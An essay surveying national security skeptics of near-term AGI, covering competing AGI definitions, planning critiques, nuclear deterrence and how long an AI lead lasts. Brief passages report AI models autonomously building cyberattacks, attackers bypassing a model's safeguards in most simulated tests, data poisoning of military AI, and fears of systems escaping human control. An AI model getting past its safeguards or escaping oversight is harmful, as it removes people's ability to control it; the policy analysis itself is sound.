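# National security skeptics of near-term AGI and their arguments

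## Who the skeptics are and what they deny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people in and around the American government believe that AGI will arrive within a few years and that states must plan for it now. Critics of this "imminence view" within the national security world include professors of international relations, former Pentagon officials and computer scientists. Some doubt that AGI is near. Others doubt that it would settle a rivalry between states, or that a defense ministry can sensibly plan around it. Their views differ more than the word "skeptic" suggests, but hardly any of them thinks AI is unimportant to armed forces.

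Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into wide and effective use, and much of the skeptics' case depends on how long this takes. For example, a laboratory might have a model that plans supply routes very well years before any army has the data, security approvals and trained staff to use it.

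Writers on both sides use "AGI" to mean different things. City Journal uses the common economic definition, programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks, and reports that some technology commenters decided AGI had arrived in the last days of 2025, after updates to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. One person can therefore believe that AGI came in 2025 and another that it never will, even if they don't disagree about any actual machine.

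A US federal document from late 2026 that mentions "superintelligence" may be about an ordinary chatbot. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions remained unchanged for the time being, and Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December.

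### The imminence view

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the imminence view its best-known form in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and his book-length essay "Situational Awareness" argued that AGI could arrive as early as 2027. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical review, lays out his reasoning. Aschenbrenner argued that AI went from roughly a preschooler's ability to a bright high schooler's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that another increase in computing power of the same size would take it to the level of a top graduate student and beyond. Such a system could do AI research itself, which would speed up further progress and lead to superintelligence before the end of the decade. Whichever of the United States and China reached superintelligence first would hold what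 strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis.

Policymakers in Washington were receptive. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to ensure that the United States reached AGI first. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now", with the latest predictions at one to three years, and in July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee. (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two of the skeptics, collected these examples in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Vandenbroeck reposted.) In April 2025 a forecasting group called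 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and defense officials begin to ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. "AI 2027" has one ending in which the developers slow down and the results are wonderful, and another in which they race and humanity dies out.

By February 2026, Marine Corps University Press had published Zweibelson's version of the argument. He expects AGI within a decade and borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison with the step from atomic to thermonuclear weapons. He calls the skeptics "boomers", meaning people in denial about where AI is headed, but concedes that delays and bottlenecks may prove them right.

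### Four separate denials

A critic can reject this argument on any of four grounds: that AGI is not close, that it would not be decisive, that it is a poor concept to plan with, or that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. People often conflate these claims, but they are logically separate, which is easiest to see in critics who make only one of them.

Kannegieter doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027. In his view, the language models of mid-2024 could not reason about situations outside their training data. He also argued that good training data might run out around 2028 and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He wrote that the world should still care about AGI even if it was delayed, and he wanted policymakers to use the extra years for safety research and for building trust between states. Some of his evidence was soon outdated. He cited a top score of 43 percent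 on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent, but OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent in December 2024.

Someone who denies that AGI would be decisive need not have any opinion about when it will arrive. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, the state that owned it might fail to subdue its rivals, because they would catch up or because its own forces would take too long to put it to use. Someone can also hold this position and fear AI greatly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Zweibelson quotes, believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, including the builders, so no state would win. The best reply in defense of the imminence view, given in "AI 2027", is that an AI that could break into an enemy's networks might matter within months, because using it would not require a brigade to retrain.

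The planning objection is that AGI is not a useful concept for making policy. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls AGI an arbitrary term without a clear definition, and irrelevant to the questions that should guide national policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu made a similar plea in the *New York Times*, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. Schmidt had also written a book with Henry Kissinger and others, and Lindsay reads its chapter on security as assuming that AGI will be a decisive factor in politics. If that reading is right, a person can expect AGI to be decisive and still think governments are wrong to fixate on it. One reply to the objection is that defense ministries plan for plenty of events they can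 neither define sharply nor date, and that waiting for a clean definition could mean waiting too long.

The remaining claim is that AGI is likely to cause a catastrophe. An enthusiast may deny only this claim, and still expect AGI to arrive next year and give his country a commanding lead. The usual answer is that even a small chance of extinction is a large risk that deserves attention.

### The people and their posts

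| Person | Post | What the person denies |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Lindsay | Associate professor, Georgia Institute of Technology | All four points |
| Jeffrey Ding | Political scientist, George Washington University | That a lead is decisive, by implication |
| Stephen Biddle | Professor of international affairs, Columbia University | That a lead is decisive, by implication |
| Michael Horowitz | Professor, University of Pennsylvania; Pentagon official, 2022 to 2024 | That AGI is a sound basis for planning |
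| Lauren Kahn | Analyst, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; former Pentagon adviser | The same |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired Air Force lieutenant general; first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018 to 2020 | None of the four directly |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering since 2025 | That catastrophe is likely |
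| Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists; wrote together at Princeton University | That AGI is decisive or a useful milestone; that catastrophe is likely |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Chief AI scientist, AI Now Institute | That AGI is a usable concept; in part, the focus on catastrophe |

Public statements are good evidence of what a person argued at the time but weaker evidence of what they think now, and most of these statements predate the results of 2026.

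Lindsay goes furthest, putting the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" and comparing talk of superintelligence to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he holds that computers do not care about anything and so cannot make the moral and institutional commitments that judgment requires. In his view, sensors can observe and automated weapons can act, but people still have to supply the goals and values that guide both, and war remains a bargain between humans who are willing to kill and die. He admits that a short essay cannot do justice to these questions.

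Two things weaken his forecast as a guide to policy. It relies on his very strict definition of AGI, so it would still be correct if a system beat people at nearly everything but failed at a few things. And a machine does not have to care about a war to find a flaw in an air-defense network. His argument is much stronger as a case that people will keep deciding what wars are for.

Ding and Biddle are included here because their theories imply that being first to AGI would matter less than Aschenbrenner supposes. The theories don't show that either man doubts AGI will arrive. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technologies such as electricity shifted the balance of power toward the countries that spread them widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that led in inventing them. Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) explains the outcomes of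 modern battles mainly by how armies use cover, dispersal and close cooperation between arms, and much less by the quality of their weapons. One reply is that both men studied tools that people had to learn to use, and an AI that could do much of the adapting itself might spread faster than any of them.

Horowitz and Kahn have both worked on emerging technology inside the Pentagon. They want Washington to put money and effort into adopting the AI it already has, and not to distort policy by "dashing for something that might not exist". That phrase expresses uncertainty about AGI, whereas Lindsay is nearly certain it will not come. Horowitz directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that published Lindsay's essay, so he and Lindsay should not count as wholly independent voices.

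Shanahan ran Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began using AI to analyze drone video in 2017, and later led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use, he argued that large language models were not ready for national security settings, least of all for fully autonomous weapons. His view deserves weight because he has fielded military AI. But it concerns current systems, and someone could share it and still expect AGI by 2030.

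Emil Michael is the easiest to misclassify. He is an under secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Ma, 2026), and he took over the department's AI portfolio in August 2025 (Pirate Wires, 2026). In September 2026 a former Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, warned in a widely read post that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Michael told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of such fears, and that markets, industry cooperation and work with the government could limit the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) gives the fullest account.

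None of that is doubt about AGI. Michael has pushed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but he also acknowledges some of its dangers. In June he called the weaponization of AI models concerning, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). His seat on Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" does not show that he expects superintelligence, since Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) describes the name as part of the rebranding of AI.

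The remaining critics come from outside government. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change economies over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly. This argument does not require capable models to be far off. They also reject the idea of AGI as a milestone after which everything changes, and they think resilience is a better answer to AI risk than measures designed around a runaway superintelligence.

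Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in 2024 that worry about hypothetical AI-made weapons of mass destruction had crowded out discussion of the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting. In 2025 she told a reporter that AGI was too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Her employer, the AI Now Institute, makes the broader political argument that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about how AI affects society, though she may not endorse every part of it.

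### AI in December 2026

The strongest public models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on November 19 in the trade publication *Defense One*, covers experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

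## The argument that AGI is too vague to plan around

To plan for a future event, a military staff needs an observable trigger, a measure that lets different observers agree the trigger has occurred, and at least a rough date. For a rival's new missile, for example, satellites can photograph the test launches, engineers can work out the range, and intelligence analysts can estimate when the missile will enter service. Critics who call AGI a poor concept to plan with argue that nobody can do this for AGI. People don't agree on what event would mark its arrival or what test would confirm it, so any forecast of its date depends on the forecaster's definition.

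Even if this argument is right that "AGI" is too vague a term to plan around, it doesn't establish how capable AI will become or how soon.

### Definitions in use, applied to the models of late 2026

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to use this definition in business. For years their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's wording is hard to apply in a contract, and in 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial definition instead, under which AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum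 profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent panel of experts to their deal to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone. The companies may have dropped it for commercial reasons unrelated to definitions. Still, they ended up without an AGI trigger despite having good lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and several years to make one work.

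Other definitions set the bar higher or lower. Bergmann and Downie's explainer for IBM, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". Senator Rounds's bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), requires only "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress created a very similar committee that December in the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), but dropped the definition. The section uses the term AGI four times without defining it.

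Only the profit figure comes with anything like a test, so most of the verdicts in this table are matters of judgment.

| Definition | Do the strongest public models of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| US Senate bill: "potential" to match people on "most" cognitive tasks | Probably. Models that solve famous open problems in mathematics and finish a day's skilled programming have a good claim, especially as potential is enough. |
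| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not yet. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still do most of the world's paid work, much of it with their hands. |
| Bergmann and Downie: matches people at any task | No. A single ordinary mental task at which people are still better is enough to fail. |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's contract: able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Nobody can tell from the model alone. The answer depends on prices, costs and competitors. |
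| US Congress, defense act: no definition | There is nothing to apply. |

The same model could therefore count as AGI under the Senate bill but not under IBM's definition. Other tests would also give conflicting results. Today's best models would presumably do well on the exam questions in math, physics and computer science that Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses to define parity between human and machine intelligence. But they would need robot bodies to pass the older tests described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car and have a fight, and the later "coffee test" requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home.

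The defense act requires the committee to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Read literally, the policy would never apply to anything, because no existing system can be more advanced than every existing system. Congress presumably meant systems more advanced than those of December 2025, in which case today's best models already qualify, whether or not they are AGI. Other parts of the section cover ordinary general-purpose AI. A definition that shifts as AI advances suits a committee whose job is to look ahead, but it would be useless as a trigger for action.

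Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" has not made the terminology clearer. Giella reports that the statutory definition it borrows covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, so it includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted, without specifying a threshold, that Congress would reserve the term for models that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close.

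### "AGI is not a milestone"

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better definition would not solve the problem. *AGI is not a milestone*, their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, argues that no single point in AI's development has the importance that the term implies. They start with the Manhattan Project, a favorite comparison of people who want a national push for AGI. In their view, the bomb made sense as a goal because its explosion was unmistakable, and because its use helped end a war quickly and then changed world politics. They expect AGI, by contrast, to be hard to recognize and to have no immediate effect.

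To explain why AGI would be hard to recognize, they imagine a much better version of o3, then OpenAI's newest model. It can find any web page it needs and download and run code. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this one could download a chess engine and beat any human. By some definitions it would be AGI. But it would probably fail badly at many real jobs, and it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers trained it again.

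Narayanan and Kapoor sort the existing definitions by what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects on the world. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so laboratory tests of the model can't settle the question. Some researchers care instead about a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands causes, but these are very hard to observe. Most definitions rely on test scores, which are easy to observe but encourage developers to build systems that beat the tests and may not be much use for anything else.

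"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the effects would come only with slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give officials no reason to act. It also follows that a government running a Manhattan Project for AGI could not tell when it had succeeded or how much more it needed to spend.

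Their claim about recognizing AGI has held up, since people still disagree about whether it is here. Their examples of what AI couldn't do have held up less well. They wrote that o3 could handle only tasks where mistakes had minor consequences, and that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. Agents now routinely take on far harder work than that.

The claim about slow effects is harder to apply to defense, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they did not analyze military AI. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, and argue that people can keep even a very capable system under human oversight. That is reassuring about a country's own systems, but a defense planner also has to worry about adversaries, who may willingly give an AI the power to break into foreign networks.

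### Who gains from the vagueness

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term's vagueness is convenient for the people selling the technology. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for something that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say its definitions mostly suit the finances of the organizations trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe following. They cite the $100 billion test and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no short definition to offer. They also think promises of AGI helped to justify the Stargate data-center project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed.

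A company does benefit from a term that lets it promise a great deal without committing to anything in particular. But the history of the Microsoft contract only partly fits the charge, because the vagueness was a nuisance to the sellers themselves and they tried to remove it. Congress also left AGI undefined, though it had nothing to sell. Much of the confusion probably has more innocent causes. People have never agreed on what intelligence is, and machines turned out to be brilliant at some mental tasks and poor at others, which is hard to capture in a one-line definition.

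A seller's motive also isn't evidence of what the product can do. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT and similar chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description was debatable in June 2025, and it is very hard to reconcile with what language models did in 2026.

### Planning without the word

Officers could plan for the collapse of North Korea without first defining "collapse." They could ask what to do if huge numbers of refugees crossed the border or if Pyongyang lost control of its warheads, and they would recognize either event. Governments can plan for advanced AI in the same way, by listing the specific abilities that would change what they have to do.

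The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025, where participants did not settle on a meaning for AGI. The federation, a nonprofit research group, had gathered about 80 people, including Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and armed forces in a lasting fog of war, and another of a system that could "automate the process of automation". The federation points out that even Sam Altman, whose company exists to build AGI, has called AGI "not a super useful term".

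The participants broadly agreed, however, that more capable and autonomous systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, encourage destabilizing military and cyber operations, and escape human control. Most of them accepted that forecasting is difficult and that preparation should start early. The federation listed "no-regrets" measures worth taking whether or not AGI was near, such as war games, independent government testing and secure channels through which AI companies could report incidents. The label is slightly too strong, since war games take up staff time that could go to fielding existing AI. Panelists were also skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that most of the work is private, global and fairly open.

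The meeting is weak evidence of a consensus in the national security world. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, co-hosted it and paid for it. People who consider the subject a waste of time were less likely to come, and participants spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't count how many agreed with each point. The meeting is better evidence that people can discuss plans for advanced AI in some detail without first agreeing on what AGI means.

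The federation proposes replacing the label with thresholds, such as the ability to automate "significant portions of R&D", to work alone over long periods, or to "meaningfully contribute" to military decisions. These phrases are hardly more precise than "AGI". In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI was already automating a significant portion of AI research. If they were right, AI had met one of the federation's thresholds in that field months before the meeting.

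A usable threshold needs numbers. For autonomous cyberattack, the threshold might be a model breaking into a realistic copy of a defended military network, without human help, in half of its attempts. For automated AI research, it might be a laboratory making progress twice as fast with its models as its staff could without them. A government can run the cyber test itself, but a copy is not the real network, so a pass would be more a warning than proof. Measuring the speed of research would require the laboratories' cooperation, which is a good argument for the reporting channels on the federation's list.

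Some legislators have chosen terms other than AGI. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Foushee offered to the next defense bill, calls for a review of catastrophic risks from "advanced artificial intelligence systems". A defense AI bill before the US Congress defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a large general-purpose model that the secretary of defense has designated as one. This definition is crude, and a secretary could designate a model too late or for bad reasons, but everyone can at least observe whether an official has signed the designation.

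Thresholds don't provide a date for AGI either. Participants at the Capitol meeting considered AGI forecasts unreliable, but noted that many experts had kept moving their forecasts earlier. A ministry can partly avoid this problem by tying its actions to test results, for example by moving critical networks to stricter defenses once a model passes the cyber threshold. It still has to guess how much warning it will get, because some preparations take years.

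The critique is therefore a reason to keep the term "AGI" out of plans, but not a reason to stop planning. The skeptics are right to object to a law, contract or war plan that takes effect "when AGI arrives". But Aschenbrenner's central claim does not depend on the term. He claims that AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development until one country is far ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, but they concede that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They add that such runaway improvement might begin before anyone has built AGI, or long after.

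## Whether a lead in advanced AI would decide a war

Even if AI does begin to speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner expects, and one country gets well ahead, that country would still have to turn its lead into power over its rivals. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, takes no position on whether AGI is near, but accepts that it would probably give its owner military advantages. Most skeptics would agree, but they doubt that the advantages would be decisive.

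No state has fought a war with AGI, so the arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical. They can show what would have to be true for a lead to settle a rivalry, but not how likely that is.

### Judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that better AI might make people more important in war. It treats AI as a technology of prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information from the available data. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Similarly, as prediction gets cheaper, armies will do more of it and will need more of the two things that go with it, good data and human judgment. Judgment here means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto professor who studies the economics of AI, and Lindsay later published a fuller version of the theory in *International Security* as *Prediction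 and Judgment* (2022).

Military writers divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI now automates the orient step, which they treat as prediction, but that the decide step still takes judgment.

Suppose a small boat is approaching a warship fast in a narrow strait. Radar and cameras pick up the boat (observe). An AI compares its shape and course with past cases and puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent (orient). The captain chooses whether to fire (decide), and a gun carries out the order (act). She should fire when the probability of an attack is greater than C/(C + H), where C is how bad it would be to kill a civilian crew and H is how bad it would be to let an attacker hit the ship. In open war she might consider killing the civilians half as bad as taking a hit, so she should fire if the probability is above one third. During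 a ceasefire the same mistake could restart the war. If that makes it twice as bad as taking a hit, she should hold fire unless the probability is above two thirds. At 50 percent, she should therefore fire in open war but hold fire during the ceasefire, and she can't work out how much the ceasefire matters from more data about boats.

The enemy can also make the AI's predictions wrong. If the AI is good at recognizing attack boats, the enemy can load explosives onto real fishing boats, and the past cases will mislead the AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to interfere often, by poisoning data, spreading disinformation and presenting morally awkward targets, so wars fought with AI may drag on. They expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect humans to keep control of strategy and command, where data are scarce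 and goals are unclear. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may fire on the wrong people.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, added that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favorable institutions, which may be missing in war. His November 2025 essay warns that states with inflated expectations of AI may miscalculate and stumble into long wars that AI does not win for them. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, similarly says that armies will not gain an advantage in decision-making by replacing military judgment with faster computation. A note under the foreword discloses that AI helped to write it.

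The theory is convincing about the AI it describes, but the 2020 paper explicitly distinguishes that AI from AGI. A current model can read the rules of engagement, the ceasefire terms and the captain's past orders, then predict what she would want. That turns part of judgment into prediction. Somebody still has to set the goals, but a staff can set many of them in advance, and Goldfarb and Lindsay agree that judgment specified in advance makes automation possible. Even if both armies still need judgment, when both have competent officers, the one with much better predictions should usually win.

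### Factories and distance

A better weapon design has no effect on a war until someone builds the weapon. In early 2022 American plants made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month. The Army set out to reach 100,000 a month by late 2025 and fell far short, although Congress supplied the money and the basic technology is more than a century old. The plants needed machine tools, explosives and trained workers, and a better plan could have sped up their supply only so much. Lindsay's essay points out that AI's data infrastructure also depends on land, labor and capital.

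Distance would also matter, and superintelligence would not change it. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese forces would fight about 100 miles from their own coast, while many American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific with their fuel and ammunition.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who calls himself a skeptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and not of AI. He wants the United States to generate more electricity, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. He warns that China might otherwise do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

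This argument works best for a long war. Both sides would fight a short one with the weapons they already had, and better software could make those weapons much more effective. Neither a cyberattack nor an update that helps existing missiles evade defenses requires a new factory. A large stock of conventional arms might also protect a country less well than it used to. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the forces America currently plans to buy cannot by themselves keep it safe from AI-enabled threats, because those forces were designed before capable machine intelligence existed. All three work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. If they are right, AI is a serious danger to existing forces, but it doesn't follow that AI alone could hold territory or replace lost ships.

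### Nuclear arsenals

A state is very hard to conquer if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could end this protection. Rodriguez, who interviewed them for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes them as saying that if it did, AI could give one state an unrivaled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. The imminence view therefore depends heavily on whether an AI-enabled disarming strike could work.

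The attacker would have to destroy the other side's silos, bombers, submarines and mobile missiles, or stop them from launching. Silos are the easiest to find, because they don't move.

Submarines are probably the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most radio signals, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. AI could pick out fainter sounds, but only from microphones close enough to record them, and the quietest submarines can be quieter than the sea around them. The attacker would have to locate every boat on patrol at the same moment and have a weapon within reach of each. That might take a huge fleet of undersea drones, which the attacker would have to build and deploy without alarming the other side. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so missing one boat would be a catastrophe. China has fewer missile submarines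 than the United States, and they are noisier, so the United States would have an easier task with AI than China would.

Missiles on trucks are more exposed. AI excels at tasks like searching satellite images, where data are plentiful and the goal is clear. But trucks can hide in tunnels and forests, and decoys are cheap. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, but a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can go 20 kilometers in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, well beyond the reach of a typical warhead's blast. The attacker would have to keep watching the truck and redirect weapons in flight, or fire from much closer.

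Destroying most of the launchers would not be enough. If a country had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 percent. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The attacker's odds could be far better if its AI found a flaw shared by every launcher, or far worse if one kind of decoy fooled it.

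Command systems seem the most obvious target for an AI, because they run on computers. An attacker might blind early-warning systems or stop a launch order from getting through. But the missiles would still exist, and nuclear states have long prepared for the loss of their leaders. British prime ministers write letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leadership died. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. Missile defenses might stop some of the surviving weapons, but a shield against dozens of them would require another huge construction project.

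Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the other side, arguing that a large AI lead could undo mutual assured destruction and that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war in hours. A lead of several years would be alarming because it would allow time to build the sensors, drones and interceptors. A lead of a few months probably would not be enough. Even with a longer lead, a president would have to bet millions of lives on an AI's estimate that the strike would work, without a full test. Meanwhile, the rival would be adding warheads and decoys, or might be tempted to attack first. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be the most dangerous.

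The nuclear argument is good against the claim that one state could impose its will on all others, but much weaker against the claim that AI could decide a particular war. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan with their nuclear arsenals intact. China could likewise lose a war over Taiwan to a country with better AI and still have its nuclear arsenal.

### How long a lead lasts

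Anyone, including a foreign army, can download and run an open-weight model. The time such models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a leader can keep an ability to itself.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the scores of the leading open-weight models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

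The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces. In October, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

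Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows some of what a leader can do with such a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of the announcement, GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and in Anthropic's simulated tests attackers got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a motive to stress the weak safeguards, but Epoch AI's figures also show a fairly quick catch-up. Five months was enough for a lot of useful defensive work, but no army could reorganize itself in that time.

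These figures don't show how large a national lead is. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the American laboratories hold back better models than the Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than the public one. A rival that matches a model may also lack the chips to run it at scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, so America could run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model.

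Other skeptics doubt that there is a single lead to hold, although the Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the idea of one finish line is misleading, because the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to innovate, one to bring AI into national security organizations and one to bring it into the economy. A country could win the first and lose the other two. This description fits the AI of 2026 well, but it would fit less well if AI could handle much of its own adoption, because winning the race to innovate would then help a great deal with the others.

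### How a short lead could grow

A lead of three months could be small or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving. If the amount of research a laboratory's AI can do doubles every year, a rival three months behind can do 84 percent as much as the leader. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave the rival with an eighth of the leader's capacity. The leader could use the extra capacity to improve its models even faster, so the lag itself might grow. This is the best reply to the figures on open-weight models, because they all come from a period when people still directed most AI research.

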